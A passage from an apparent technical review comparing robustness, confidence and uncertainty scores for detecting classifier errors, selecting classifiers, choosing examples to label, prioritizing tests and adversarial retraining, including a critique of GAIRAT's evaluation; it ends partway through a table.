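With naive Bayes and full training sets, the local score beat the confidence more often than not but was worse on average, because its losses were larger than its gains. Its biggest gain in AU-ARC was 0.024, and its biggest loss was 0.054, on SPECT Heart, a set of heart-scan records with 22 features. The AU-ARC there was 0.892 for the local score, 0.946 for the confidence and 0.951 for the best uncertainty measure.

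The global score did far worse on SPECT Heart, at 0.574. A ranking can reach 0.951 only if the classifier is right at least 70% of the time, and a random order would then average at least 0.70, so the global score was worse than chance. It favours common inputs, so these must have had more of the errors on this dataset. That could happen if healthy patients share a few common patterns that some ill patients also show, while most ill patients have unusual patterns that are easy to recognise.

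The results with corrupted data look stronger. If chance alone decided each dataset, a split as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time, though this treats the 14 datasets as independent, and they include two closely related pairs. But the shift favored the local score, as it did in the experiments on artificial data, because replacing feature values at random is close to contaminating each feature's distribution.

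### One split is not enough

For the two tests with full training sets, Detavernier and De Bock report a single AU-ARC per score and dataset, with no interval and no mention of repeated splits. Many of the differences are too small to mean much on their own. On a lymph-node disease dataset with 148 records, about 59 of them in the test set, the local score had an AU-ARC of 0.951 with naive Bayes, compared with 0.948 for the confidence. Moving a single error four places in the middle of the ranking would change the AU-ARC by as much as that difference.

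The results can vary between runs. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) tested naive Bayes on the same 14 datasets three months before the March run. In that earlier run, the local score was best on only 4 datasets and beat the confidence on 6, compared with 8 in March. The winner of that comparison changed between the two runs on four datasets, all with fewer than 1,000 records. On a heart-disease dataset, the AU-ARC of the confidence itself rose from 0.762 to 0.868, probably in large part because the records were split differently into training and test sets.

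Some results held up in both runs. The local score was clearly better on the larger solar-flare dataset and on the grades of students taking Portuguese. It also did worse on SPECT Heart both times, but its AU-ARC was the same to four decimal places, so the two runs almost certainly used the same predefined test set.

In September 2026, Detavernier and De Bock repeated the whole procedure ten times on 11 of the datasets. They also reported the classifiers' accuracy on the predictions that remained at particular rejection rates. The table gives the averages for confidence, the local score and epistemic uncertainty, which measures disagreement in the ensemble.

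| Classifier | Predictions set aside | Confidence | Local score | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 25% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 84.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 75% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 90% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Generative forest | 10% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 83.7% |
| Generative forest | 25% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 85.7% |
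| Generative forest | 75% | 84.2% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Generative forest | 90% | 81.4% | 90.2% | 91.7% |

For naive Bayes, the confidence and the local score perform almost equally well until 90% of the predictions have been rejected. For generative forests, the local score performs much better, but only at high rejection rates. A clinic whose doctors can recheck one case in ten would gain nothing from the local score with either classifier. A company that wants to automate only the most reliable quarter of its decisions would gain 5.5 percentage points of accuracy by using the local score with a forest.

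The forests' confidence follows a different pattern from the other results in this table. Rejecting more predictions should raise the accuracy of the rest, but accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4% as the rejection rate rose from 25% to 90%. The forests were therefore wrong unusually often when they were most confident. This is likely because the class probabilities at each leaf are the class proportions among its training records, so a leaf with three records of the same class gives that class a probability of 1. Much of the local score's advantage may come from this weakness, and smoothing the leaf probabilities might reduce that advantage.

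Retraining the forest ten times also fixes the problem, as the last column shows. Unlike the ensemble, the local score needs no retraining, which may take a lot of computation or be impossible if the user no longer has the training data.

The choice of neighbourhood made a modest difference. The local score in the table uses epsilon-contamination. Detavernier and De Bock also tried total variation distance and chi-squared divergence, which penalises a change to a probability more heavily when that probability is small. The chi-squared version had the highest mean AU-ARC for naive Bayes, 0.884, compared with 0.879 for the classifier's confidence. Total variation was best for forests and worst of the three for naive Bayes. Detavernier and De Bock don't name a best score because the differences are small and the order depends on the model and the rejection rate. A user who tried several neighbourhoods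 and kept the best one would need new data to measure its performance.

### Combining the two rankings

If robustness and uncertainty catch different errors, using both should work better than using either. In both comparisons, Detavernier and De Bock tested this by averaging positions. Suppose prediction i is at position uᵢ when they rank the predictions from most to least uncertain, and at position rᵢ when they rank them from least to most robust. Its combined value is

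hᵢ = γuᵢ + (1 − γ)rᵢ,

and they set aside the predictions with the lowest values first. A prediction at position 10 for uncertainty and 50 for robustness gets a value of 40 if γ = 0.25. With γ = 1 only uncertainty counts, and with γ = 0 only robustness does.

They looked for the γ that gave the highest AU-ARC on the training records. In the March version, they then moved that γ towards 0 or 1 to limit overfitting, using cross-validation to choose how far.

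With naive Bayes, Detavernier and De Bock combined the local robustness score with aleatoric uncertainty. The combination beat both scores on 4 of the 14 datasets, matched the better one on 4 and did worse than the better one on 6. Its mean AU-ARC was 0.898, compared with 0.894 for aleatoric uncertainty alone. They conclude that the combination wins in most cases, but they count ties as wins, and ties usually occurred because γ had been set to 0 or 1, which meant the combination ignored one of the two scores.

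The global score was more useful combined with aleatoric uncertainty than on its own. The combination beat either measure alone on 8 datasets. This makes sense because the global score reflects how common the input is, which aleatoric uncertainty leaves out.

The weak point is the choice of γ. On the Portuguese student data with naive Bayes, the procedure chose a γ of 1.00, which ignores robustness, although the best value for the test set was 0.01. The combination had an AU-ARC of 0.931, while the local score alone had 0.944. With generative forests and the local score, the chosen γ was 0 or 1 on 12 of the 14 datasets, though the best value was often in between.

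This is probably because the procedure chooses γ on the same records that trained the classifier. A classifier makes fewer and different errors on records it has already seen, so those errors are a poor guide to which score will find the errors on new records. A separate validation set would avoid this, but Detavernier and De Bock did not want to withhold data from training. Another option would be to split the training set into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

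Small differences in AU-ARC can still matter at a particular rejection rate. In the earlier run, combining entropy with the global score gave an AU-ARC of 0.998 on the breast-cancer data, compared with 0.997 for entropy alone. Yet when 10% of the predictions were set aside, the combination left fewer than half as many errors as entropy alone, according to Detavernier and De Bock. Accuracy improved by a little over one percentage point, or about three of the roughly 246 remaining predictions, so this result too needs checking on more data.

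### A score from the two highest probabilities

The global and local scores need a model of how features and classes occur together. Most modern classifiers, including neural networks, learn only the probability of each class given the features. Lassance and De Bock therefore propose a score that needs nothing more than the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two most probable classes:

r = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁.

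The score is based on measuring the distance between two distributions by their odds. Suppose the classifier gives the leading class a probability of p₁ = 0.75 and the runner-up p₂ = 0.25, so the odds are 3 to 1. Another distribution can change the prediction only if it shifts those odds by a factor of at least 3. Lassance and De Bock prove that a shift of exactly p₁/p₂ is also enough by constructing a distribution that makes the runner-up more common and the leading class less common throughout. They convert the factor into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting its inverse from 1, which here gives 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

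With two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁, and the score becomes

r = (2p₁ − 1) / p₁ = 2 − 1/p₁.

In any two-class problem, the odds-ratio score always rises with the classifier's confidence, p₁, so both rank predictions in the same order. For example, confidences of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 give scores of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89. The score therefore adds nothing to the confidence for detecting errors.

With three or more classes, robustness and confidence can rank predictions differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give a robustness score of 0.50, while 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give 0.33. The first prediction has lower confidence but higher robustness because its runner-up is further behind in relative terms. If the probabilities are right, the first prediction will be wrong 50% of the time and the second 40%, so confidence ranks them correctly. The odds-ratio score could do better only if the probabilities are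 wrong and a close runner-up is a better sign of this than low confidence.

For a network with a softmax output, the ratio p₁/p₂ equals e^m, where m is the logit margin. The odds-ratio score is then 1 − e^(−m), which rises with m. Although its derivation from neighbourhoods of distributions is new, the score therefore ranks predictions exactly as the logit margin does, for any number of classes.

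Lassance and De Bock tested the score on 15 datasets, averaging the accuracy-rejection curves over 15 random splits of each. For random forests, generative forests and two forms of gradient boosting (which builds many small decision trees one after another), accuracy rose as they set aside the lowest-scoring predictions. The odds-ratio score also performed better than the local score for generative forests. On a dataset about university students, the local score was poor at finding errors, while the odds-ratio score remained useful.

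That last result conflicts with the finding that the local score does best for generative forests. Lassance and De Bock mention that the earlier tests allowed only discrete features, while all of their own datasets include continuous ones. This could plausibly explain the conflict, but they have not tested it.

The experiment includes no curve for the classifier's confidence, which would have been the natural comparison. On datasets with two classes, such as the diabetes dataset, that curve would have coincided with the robustness score's curve. The experiment therefore shows that the score is related to errors, as expected of anything so close to the confidence, but it does not show whether the score improves on the confidence where the two differ.

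Temperature scaling, the usual way to do the calibration that Lassance and De Bock recommend, does not improve the ranking of a neural network's predictions. It divides all the logits by the same number, so every logit margin shrinks by the same factor and the predictions stay in the same order. The scores become more moderate, which helps a user who reads them as numbers, but the overconfident errors are still ranked too high.

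### Confidence is hard to beat in image networks

Nobody has yet calculated the global or local score for a large image network. Detavernier and De Bock call image classification a promising next step because distribution shift is common there.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. It tested each score on ordinary test images, on several kinds of distribution shift and on images from classes absent from the training data. It evaluated the scores by the average error rate on the predictions kept, which is one minus the AU-ARC. No published alternative beat the classifier's confidence across this range of tests. Confidence here includes the average confidence over several runs of the network. Alternatives did better mainly when the images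 came from entirely new classes.

None of the 13 scores was a robustness score in the sense used here. The closest was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and so shows how the output changes when the model changes. With a convolutional network, averaging the confidence over these runs raised the AU-ARC from 0.938 to 0.947 on the wildlife photographs. With a vision transformer, it lowered the AU-ARC from 0.938 to 0.696 on tissue samples under distribution shift. Part of that fall may come from lower accuracy, since dropout also changes the predictions.

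Jaeger and colleagues also scored predictions by how much the 50 runs disagreed, which is closer to robustness. For the convolutional network, disagreement did worse than the averaged confidence on all 12 test sets without new classes. The runs were more useful for improving the confidence than for measuring how easily the prediction changed.

Their results show that rounding can affect any such comparison. Computers usually store a network's probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds very high confidences to exactly 1. Those predictions are then tied and can't be ranked against each other. This happened to 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10, and calculating the softmax with 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. A score based on logits avoids most of this rounding, so it could appear to beat the confidence by a wide margin only because of the number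 format.

The most direct test for input changes is *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026), which alters each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six versions for which the predicted class stays the same. The consistency score is the average of label stability and a second measure, which is high when the confidence changes little.

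The consistency score was worse than the confidence at detecting errors in every family of networks. Across 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, its AUROC for errors averaged 0.819, against 0.876 for the confidence, and was lower in all 16. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.043 to 0.073. For transformers, the averages were 0.855 and 0.891. The difference was smallest, at 0.016, for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, though the consistency score still had the higher AUROC in only 3 of 42 runs. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to calculate as the confidence.

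Label stability alone had an AUROC of only 0.700. With six altered versions, it can take just seven values, and most predictions keep the same label in all six, so they are tied. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, where a second check would be most valuable, its AUROC was 0.508, no better than guessing, while the logit margin still achieved 0.773. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used the confidence and the margin changed the AUROC by 0.001.

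The logit margin did about as well as the confidence, with 0.874 for the convolutional networks and 0.895 for the transformers. The odds-ratio score produces the same ranking as the margin, so it has the same results and was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the confidence on these networks.

Two images with the same logits have the same confidence and margin, even if one is classified correctly and the other wrongly. Consistency can help tell them apart only if the logits of the wrongly classified image tend to move more when someone alters the image. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* proves that if this movement is unrelated to correctness once the logits are known, no score that adds consistency to the logits can beat the best score based on the logits alone. In the paper's experiments, the logits of images with similar margins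 moved by almost the same amount whether the images were classified correctly or wrongly. The size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

Retinal scans show that a classifier's errors can be stable. A ResNet-18 classified only 63% of the scans correctly, yet on average 91% of a scan's altered versions received the same prediction as the original. The 91% is slightly inflated because the rotation had no effect on these very small images. The training data also contained far more healthy eyes than the test data. A classifier that has learned the wrong class proportions will favour the classes that were common in training, even when an image is slightly blurred. Correcting the probabilities for this mismatch closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

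As with dropout, averaging the outputs of the extra runs worked better than measuring their disagreement. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the ordinary confidence. In a separate group of 13 networks, the averaged confidence only matched the ordinary one, at 0.865, while counting how many copies kept their class gave 0.742.

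### When the confidence itself is misleading

The theorem also suggests that consistency might help when something has distorted the logits. Noise in an image can make a network overconfident, and a slight blur may remove enough noise to reveal the overconfidence. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, consistency found errors that the logit margin missed, and the gain was larger for more overconfident networks. But the gain did not carry over to kinds of distribution shift that the researchers had not included when fitting the method, so a user would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

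Attacks are a more extreme case. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, the consistency score separated attacked from unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.83. The classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because attacked images often received higher confidences than unaltered ones. An attacker who knew about the consistency score could evade it, but far fewer of their attacks then succeeded.

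Other scores can also supplement the confidence under distribution shift. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) score how typical an image's features are for the predicted class, using the part of the features that has little effect on the confidence. Their method matched or beat the confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, even though they set it up using only unshifted data. The gains were largest for networks whose confidence was already poor at detecting errors on ordinary validation data. Checking how well the confidence detects errors on such data would be an easy first step before calculating a robustness score, because there is little to gain if the confidence already ranks the errors well.

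## Can the scores guide the choice of classifiers, training data and tests?

Error detection means finding the predictions of a given classifier that should be distrusted. People who build classifiers also have to decide which classifier to use, which examples to pay someone to label, and which inputs to test. They often have to decide before anyone knows the true classes, and most robustness scores can be computed without them.

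### Choosing a classifier for each input

The usual way to choose between classifiers is to measure their accuracy on validation data and use the best one for every input. Dynamic selection instead chooses a classifier for each input, on the assumption that each classifier is an expert in a different region of the feature space (*On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning*, 2018). The standard methods find the labelled examples closest to the new input and favour the classifiers that did well on them.

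Lassance and De Bock use robustness instead of neighbours. Let M₁ be the most accurate classifier on the validation data and M₂ the second most accurate, with scores r₁(x) and r₂(x) for an input x. The score is their odds-ratio score, which is one minus the second-highest class probability divided by the highest. The rule is to use M₂ if

r₂(x) / r₁(x) > t

and M₁ otherwise. The threshold t comes from the validation data, and there are two versions of the rule. RS-D (for "direct") picks the t that gives the combined classifier the highest validation accuracy. RS-I (for "indirect") looks only at the cases above t, and picks the t at which M₂'s accuracy on those cases exceeds M₁'s by the most.

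Suppose that among the 10 validation cases with the highest ratios, M₂ is right on 8 and M₁ on 4. Among the top 40, M₂ is right on 32 and M₁ on 26. Switching to M₂ for the top 40 gives six more correct predictions, while switching for the top 10 gives four more, so RS-D selects the top 40. RS-I selects only the top 10, because M₂'s lead there is 40 percentage points, compared with 15 for the top 40.

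The form of the score matters here, although it did not matter for ranking one classifier's predictions. If M₁ favours its class by 10 to 1 and M₂ by 1,000 to 1, the scores are 0.900 and 0.999, and the ratio of M₂'s score to M₁'s is only 1.11. If the odds are 1.25 to 1 and 2.5 to 1, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and the ratio is 3. The raw odds would put the two cases in the opposite order, with ratios of 100 and 2. Because the score cannot exceed 1, the ratio can be high only when M₁'s prediction is fragile, which seems a sensible condition for overruling the better classifier.

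Lassance and De Bock tested both rules on 15 datasets with three base classifiers: a random forest and two forms of gradient boosting. They split each dataset at random 15 times, using 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also tested four standard dynamic selection methods for comparison. RS-D had a higher average accuracy than the single best classifier on 10 datasets, and RS-I did on 11. The best of the standard methods, KNORA-U and META-DES, each did on 10.

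They then repeated the test after replacing some of the labels in the training and validation data with random wrong ones. With 5% of labels corrupted, RS-D beat the single best classifier on 9 datasets and RS-I beat it on 12, while none of the four standard methods beat it on more than 7. The table also shows the average change in accuracy across all 15 datasets, calculated from the published results.

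| Labels corrupted | RS-D: datasets won | RS-I: datasets won | META-DES: datasets won | RS-D: mean change | RS-I: mean change | META-DES: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | 10 | −0.02 points | +0.03 points | −0.22 points |
| 5% | 9 | 12 | 6 | +0.10 points | +0.04 points | −0.20 points |
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 6 | +0.11 points | +0.02 points | −0.27 points |
| 20% | 11 | 11 | 8 | +0.25 points | +0.09 points | −0.22 points |

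The gains were tiny. With clean labels, RS-D gained 0.36 points on "gesture", a set of hand-movement recordings, which is about five more correct predictions out of 1,480. Its largest gain was 0.46 points on the diabetes dataset, or one extra correct prediction in every two splits. It lost 1.4 points on "vowel", a speech dataset, which was enough to make its average gain over the 15 datasets negative. On the same dataset, RS-I lost 0.4 points and META-DES lost 3.0.

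The vowel result looks like overfitting. The random forest was 95.6% accurate on that dataset and the next best classifier 90.0%, so there was little reason to switch. But RS-D can always match M₁'s accuracy on the validation data by never switching, so it switches whenever a few cases favour M₂ by chance. The validation set had only about 150 cases. Lassance and De Bock suggest first testing whether one classifier is clearly better than the others, and using RS-I if it is.

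Counting wins hides losses of this kind. With 5% of labels corrupted, always using the random forest would have beaten the single best classifier on 8 datasets, more than any of the four standard methods did. But it would have lost almost 11 points on one of the other seven.

Lassance and De Bock report no significance tests, so it is unclear how many of these wins would recur with new splits. If RS-D were no better than the single best classifier, it would still win on 10 or more of the 15 datasets about 15% of the time, on 11 or more about 6% of the time, and on 12 or more about 2% of the time. These percentages are too low, because two of the datasets are versions of the same one. The results with corrupted labels come from the same 15 datasets, so they are not independent confirmation.

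The comparison with the standard methods is more convincing. Those methods did poorly whenever one classifier was much better than the others. They judge a classifier by at most ten neighbours, and with 20% of labels corrupted, two of those ten will be wrong on average. RS-D and RS-I fit a single number to the whole validation set, so corrupted labels affect them less.

It is still uncertain whether the rules work because they use robustness. On datasets with two classes, the odds-ratio score is the confidence on a different scale, so the rules compare the confidences of two classifiers. Lassance and De Bock say that measures of uncertainty could serve the same purpose, but they did not test any. They also did not compare the rules with averaging the class probabilities of the three classifiers, which needs no threshold. They presented the work in August 2026, and no other group appears to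 have repeated it yet.

### Comparing whole classifiers

Someone choosing one network to deploy can compare the scores of several networks across a test set. Robust accuracy compares them at a single distance, which can be misleading. Suppose two networks each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. Network A has 60 correct predictions with an input margin above 4 brightness steps and 50 with a margin above 8. Network B has 75 above 4 and 30 above 8. B is better against an attacker limited to 4 steps, and A is better against one limited to 8. Plotting the full distribution of margins for each network shows the distances at which their ranking changes.

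Robustness scores can be used to compare two networks only if they have the same unit for both. Input margins meet this condition because they are measured in brightness steps, but logit margins don't, so a user has to set the logit threshold separately for each network. Even with input margins, a network will look more robust than it is if the attack used to estimate them works badly on it.

The best classifier can also change with the rejection rate, as it did in the simulation by Nadeem and colleagues. On one dataset, Lassance and De Bock found that the random forest initially performed worse than both gradient boosting classifiers, but outperformed them once the least robust 20% of each classifier's predictions were set aside.

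### Choosing which examples to label

Unlabelled images are often free, but labelling them may take an expert's time. Active learning is meant to produce an accurate classifier from fewer labels by choosing which examples to label. Each round trains the classifier on the labels available so far and uses it to choose the next batch of examples. A person then labels that batch, and the process repeats.

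An example with one feature shows why it can help to label fragile predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 tumours of different sizes, and every tumour above some unknown size is malignant. A classifier sets its cutoff midway between the largest known benign tumour and the smallest known malignant one. The most useful tumour to label is the one nearest that cutoff, where the prediction is most fragile, because its label rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Around ten labels are therefore enough to find the correct cutoff, while random labelling would need hundreds to come as close.

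This argument assumes that the classes are cleanly separated. Where benign and malignant tumours overlap in size, labels near the cutoff are almost random, so it takes many of them to locate the best cutoff. Selecting fragile predictions also never reveals errors far from the boundary. If the classifier has missed a whole group of small malignant tumours, its wrong predictions for them will be robust, so those tumours will not be selected for labelling.

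Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, tested the idea on image networks. They estimated each image's input margin with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear near the image, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the predicted class changes. In each round, their method ran DeepFool on a random pool of unlabelled images and requested labels for those that needed the smallest changes to switch class. It then added both the original and the altered copy of each image to the training set under the same label, assuming that such a small change does not affect the true class.

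They compared this with random selection and five other methods. Of those five, uncertainty selection, as they call it, labels the images with the highest entropy, while core-set selection ignores the boundary and chooses images spread out to represent the whole collection. The datasets were MNIST, pictures of shoes and bags, and four classes of Quick-Draw doodles. The two networks, LeNet5 and VGG8, were small. The table shows the average accuracy over five trials after 1,000 labels.

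| Dataset | Network | Smallest margin | Core-set | Highest entropy | Random | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | VGG8 | 98.6% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Shoes and bags | LeNet5 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Shoes and bags | VGG8 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 83.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Quick-Draw | LeNet5 | 91.1% | 90.5% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 95.5% |
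| Quick-Draw | VGG8 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% | 96.8% |

Selecting by margin beat random selection by 1.0 to 4.1 points in all six rows. But with only 100 labels, it reached 94.6% on shoes and bags with LeNet5, compared with 95.5% for random selection, although Ducoffe and Precioso write that it was always better than random. The boundary may be too inaccurate that early in training for closeness to it to mean much.

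Entropy did much worse. On MNIST with 100 labels, LeNet5 reached 58% with entropy and 78% with random selection. This may be because the highest-scoring images resemble one another, so labeling ten of them teaches the network little more than labeling one. Selecting by margin should have the same problem, and Ducoffe and Precioso propose also requiring the chosen images to differ. Core-set selection already avoids near-duplicates, which may be why it came so close without using the boundary.

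Some of the gaps are hard to trust. For shoes and bags with VGG8, accuracy for entropy was 83.75% at 100, 500, 800 and 1,000 labels, although the training set grew tenfold. Either those runs failed, or the table repeats an earlier value.

The altered copies are a bigger problem for interpreting the results. With 1,000 labels, the margin method trained on about 2,000 images, while core-set, entropy and random selection trained on 1,000. To get roughly the accuracy of training on all 60,000 MNIST images, LeNet5 needed 1,210 labels with the margin method and 1,810 with core-set selection. Counting the copies, it trained on 2,410 images with the margin method and 1,810 with core-set selection. The copies need no labelling, so a user would still save money. But Ducoffe and Precioso did not test the other methods with altered copies or the margin method without them, so part of the gain may come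 from the copies rather than from the choice of images.

The experiment on transfer is more encouraging. An input margin is specific to one network, and a developer may later switch to another. Ducoffe and Precioso therefore used one network to select 1,000 images and trained another on them. In five of six cases, the new network was more accurate than when trained on random images. In the sixth, on Quick-Draw, its accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 89.4% for random images. Selection was also fairly quick, taking about two minutes to choose 10 MNIST images out of 800, compared with 13 to 15 minutes for core-set selection.

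### Choosing which inputs to test

A company that has deployed a classifier may collect millions of unlabelled inputs but have the budget to label only a few thousand. To find the classifier's mistakes, it should start with the inputs most likely to be misclassified. This is the same error-detection problem as choosing which predictions a doctor should check, except that the limit is the labelling budget rather than the doctor's time.

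Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 ways of ordering the inputs. They repeated an earlier study of DeepGini, a score equal to one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks, three with images and one classifying film reviews as positive or negative. One of the scores was p₁ − p₂, the difference between the two highest probabilities. Its inventors justify it by saying that a small difference indicates a nearby decision boundary.

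Weiss and Tonella measured how early the errors came in each order. On a long list, their measure is one minus the errors' average position, given as a fraction of the list's length. If 20% of the predictions are wrong and all of them come first, their average position is 10%, so the measure is 90%. A random order gives 50%. The best possible value depends on the error rate, as it does for the AU-ARC. If 40% of the predictions are wrong, no order can exceed 80%.

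| Test data | p₁ − p₂ | Confidence | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, corrupted images added | 88.6% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted images added | 71.8% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 70.8% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images added | 68.5% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
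| Film reviews | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Film reviews, corrupted texts added | 68.9% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 68.9% |

The four scores did about equally well, and the one meant to reflect the distance to the boundary had no consistent advantage. Their results for film reviews were identical because all four produce the same order when there are only two classes. They all did better than neuron coverage, a family of measures based on which parts of the network an input activates. Most of those measures did about as well as a random order.

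Monte Carlo dropout, again the tested method closest to a robustness score, gave mixed results. With 200 runs per input, it did best on corrupted MNIST images, at 90.6%. On film reviews it reached only 60.4%, against 73.5% for confidence. It was also slow, taking 221 seconds on MNIST instead of about one. Weiss and Tonella did not test input margins or average-case robustness, so the evidence on robustness scores for this use is indirect. This evidence agrees with the error-detection results for image networks, where confidence was also hard to beat.

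They also found a flaw in the earlier study of DeepGini, which used attacked images as the difficult test cases. Such images usually lie just past the decision boundary, so any score based on the class probabilities finds them easily. DeepGini scored above 98% with attacked MNIST images, but only 87.8% with corrupted ones. A developer who wants to find errors on ordinary inputs should therefore not choose a score by how well it finds attacked images.

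Misclassified inputs are not always the most useful examples for further training. Weiss and Tonella note that a developer choosing training examples wants inputs of a kind that the training data lacked. When they added the inputs selected with each measure to the training data, DeepGini usually did better on the image tasks than the coverage measures and an older distance-based measure called surprise, though sometimes only narrowly. On corrupted film reviews, two surprise measures, which reflect how unusual an input's internal activations are, did clearly better than DeepGini.

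### Choosing attacked images for retraining

Developers who want a network that resists attacks can retrain it on altered images. Since attacks can produce far more of these than anyone wants to train on, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, propose a way of choosing among them. Their score applies to an image that someone has already altered by up to a distance ε. It uses the loss, a number that training tries to reduce and that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. The score is

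ε × ‖∇ loss‖,

where ∇ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It estimates how much further the loss could rise if the image moved another ε in the worst direction. A score near zero means that the attack has already found a peak. This is a measure of how thorough the attack was, and unlike an input margin it doesn't give the distance to the boundary.

Wang and colleagues use two strategies to select images by score. One takes half of its images from the top of the ranking and half from the bottom. The other divides the range of scores into equal intervals and draws the same number of images from each. Both select a mixture of strong and weak attacks. They compared the two strategies with DeepGini, which selects the images with the most evenly spread class probabilities.

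Researchers generated pools of altered images from four datasets with attacks and three testing tools, selected 1% to 10% of each pool, and retrained small networks on the selected images. The increase in robustness was between 30% and 85% larger on average than with DeepGini, depending on the pool. Retraining on images from attacks reduced accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, from 90.4% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.8% to 87.1% on SVHN.

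The main weakness is the measure of robustness, which was accuracy on images from FGSM and PGD, two attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. The same attacks, with the same settings, had supplied one of the training pools. Networks retrained on that pool did noticeably worse on images from the three testing tools. On CIFAR-10, networks retrained with the strategy of taking both ends classified 18% to 25% of those images correctly, which is still about twice the 9% to 13% with DeepGini.

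The paper's definition of robustness requires a new attack on each network, but its description of the experiment mentions one set of attacked images per dataset. If the retrained networks were tested only on that set, nobody searched them for new weaknesses. The comparison of selection strategies also omits random selection, which might have beaten DeepGini too, because DeepGini tended to pick images with low loss. Wang and colleagues say they avoided more rigorous measures such as CLEVER because a single input can take hours.

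### Weighting training examples by how easily they flip

A developer can keep all the training examples and give the fragile ones more weight, rather than choosing among them. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called GAIRAT that does this. GAIRAT's history shows that using the same attack for both the training signal and the test can cause problems.

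Standard adversarial training replaces each training image with a copy that an attack has altered to be as hard as possible to classify, then trains the network to reduce the average loss on those copies. Zhang and colleagues argue that this treats too many images alike. After the first stage of training, the network withstands the attack on most training images, so the loss on these safe images can dominate the average while the network learns little from the few that the attack still flips. They connect this with robust overfitting, where robustness keeps improving on the training images but gets worse on new ones.

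In ordinary training, the loss is larger for examples near the boundary, so they automatically get more weight. Zhang and colleagues say that this works less well in adversarial training, because the network learns to avoid large losses on attacked images, so the loss no longer separates important images from unimportant ones. They therefore add the weights explicitly.

To find the weights, GAIRAT counts how many steps an image withstands during the attack. The attack is PGD, which shifts every input value by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this K times while staying within a set distance of the original. Let κ be the number of steps that begin with the image still in its correct class. It is 0 for an image that the network already misclassifies and K for one that stays in its class before every step. One version of the weight is

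ω = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))],

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1, and λ controls how strongly the weights differ. As λ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes standard adversarial training. With λ = 0 and ten steps, the weights are as follows.

| Steps withstood (κ) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (ω) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

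The method divides each image's weight by the total weight of its batch. If two images in a batch of ten flip after three steps and the other eight withstand all ten steps, the two that flipped receive more than 99.9% of the weight. All images have equal weight for the first 30 of 100 passes through the training data, because the boundary is still too inaccurate for κ to be informative.

κ is a cheap stand-in for the input margin, since the attack has to run anyway. It is also a crude one. With ten steps it has only 11 possible values, and it depends on how well the attack works as well as on how far away the boundary is.

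The first results looked very good. Zhang and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 53.8% with GAIRAT and 46.7% with standard adversarial training. At the best checkpoint, the gain was 5.9 points. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about one point.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then changed the attack by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before calculating the loss that the attack is meant to raise. The predictions stay the same because the largest logit remains the largest, but the attack searches in a different direction.

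| Attack | Source of the figures | Standard adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zhang and colleagues | 86.6% | 85.5% |
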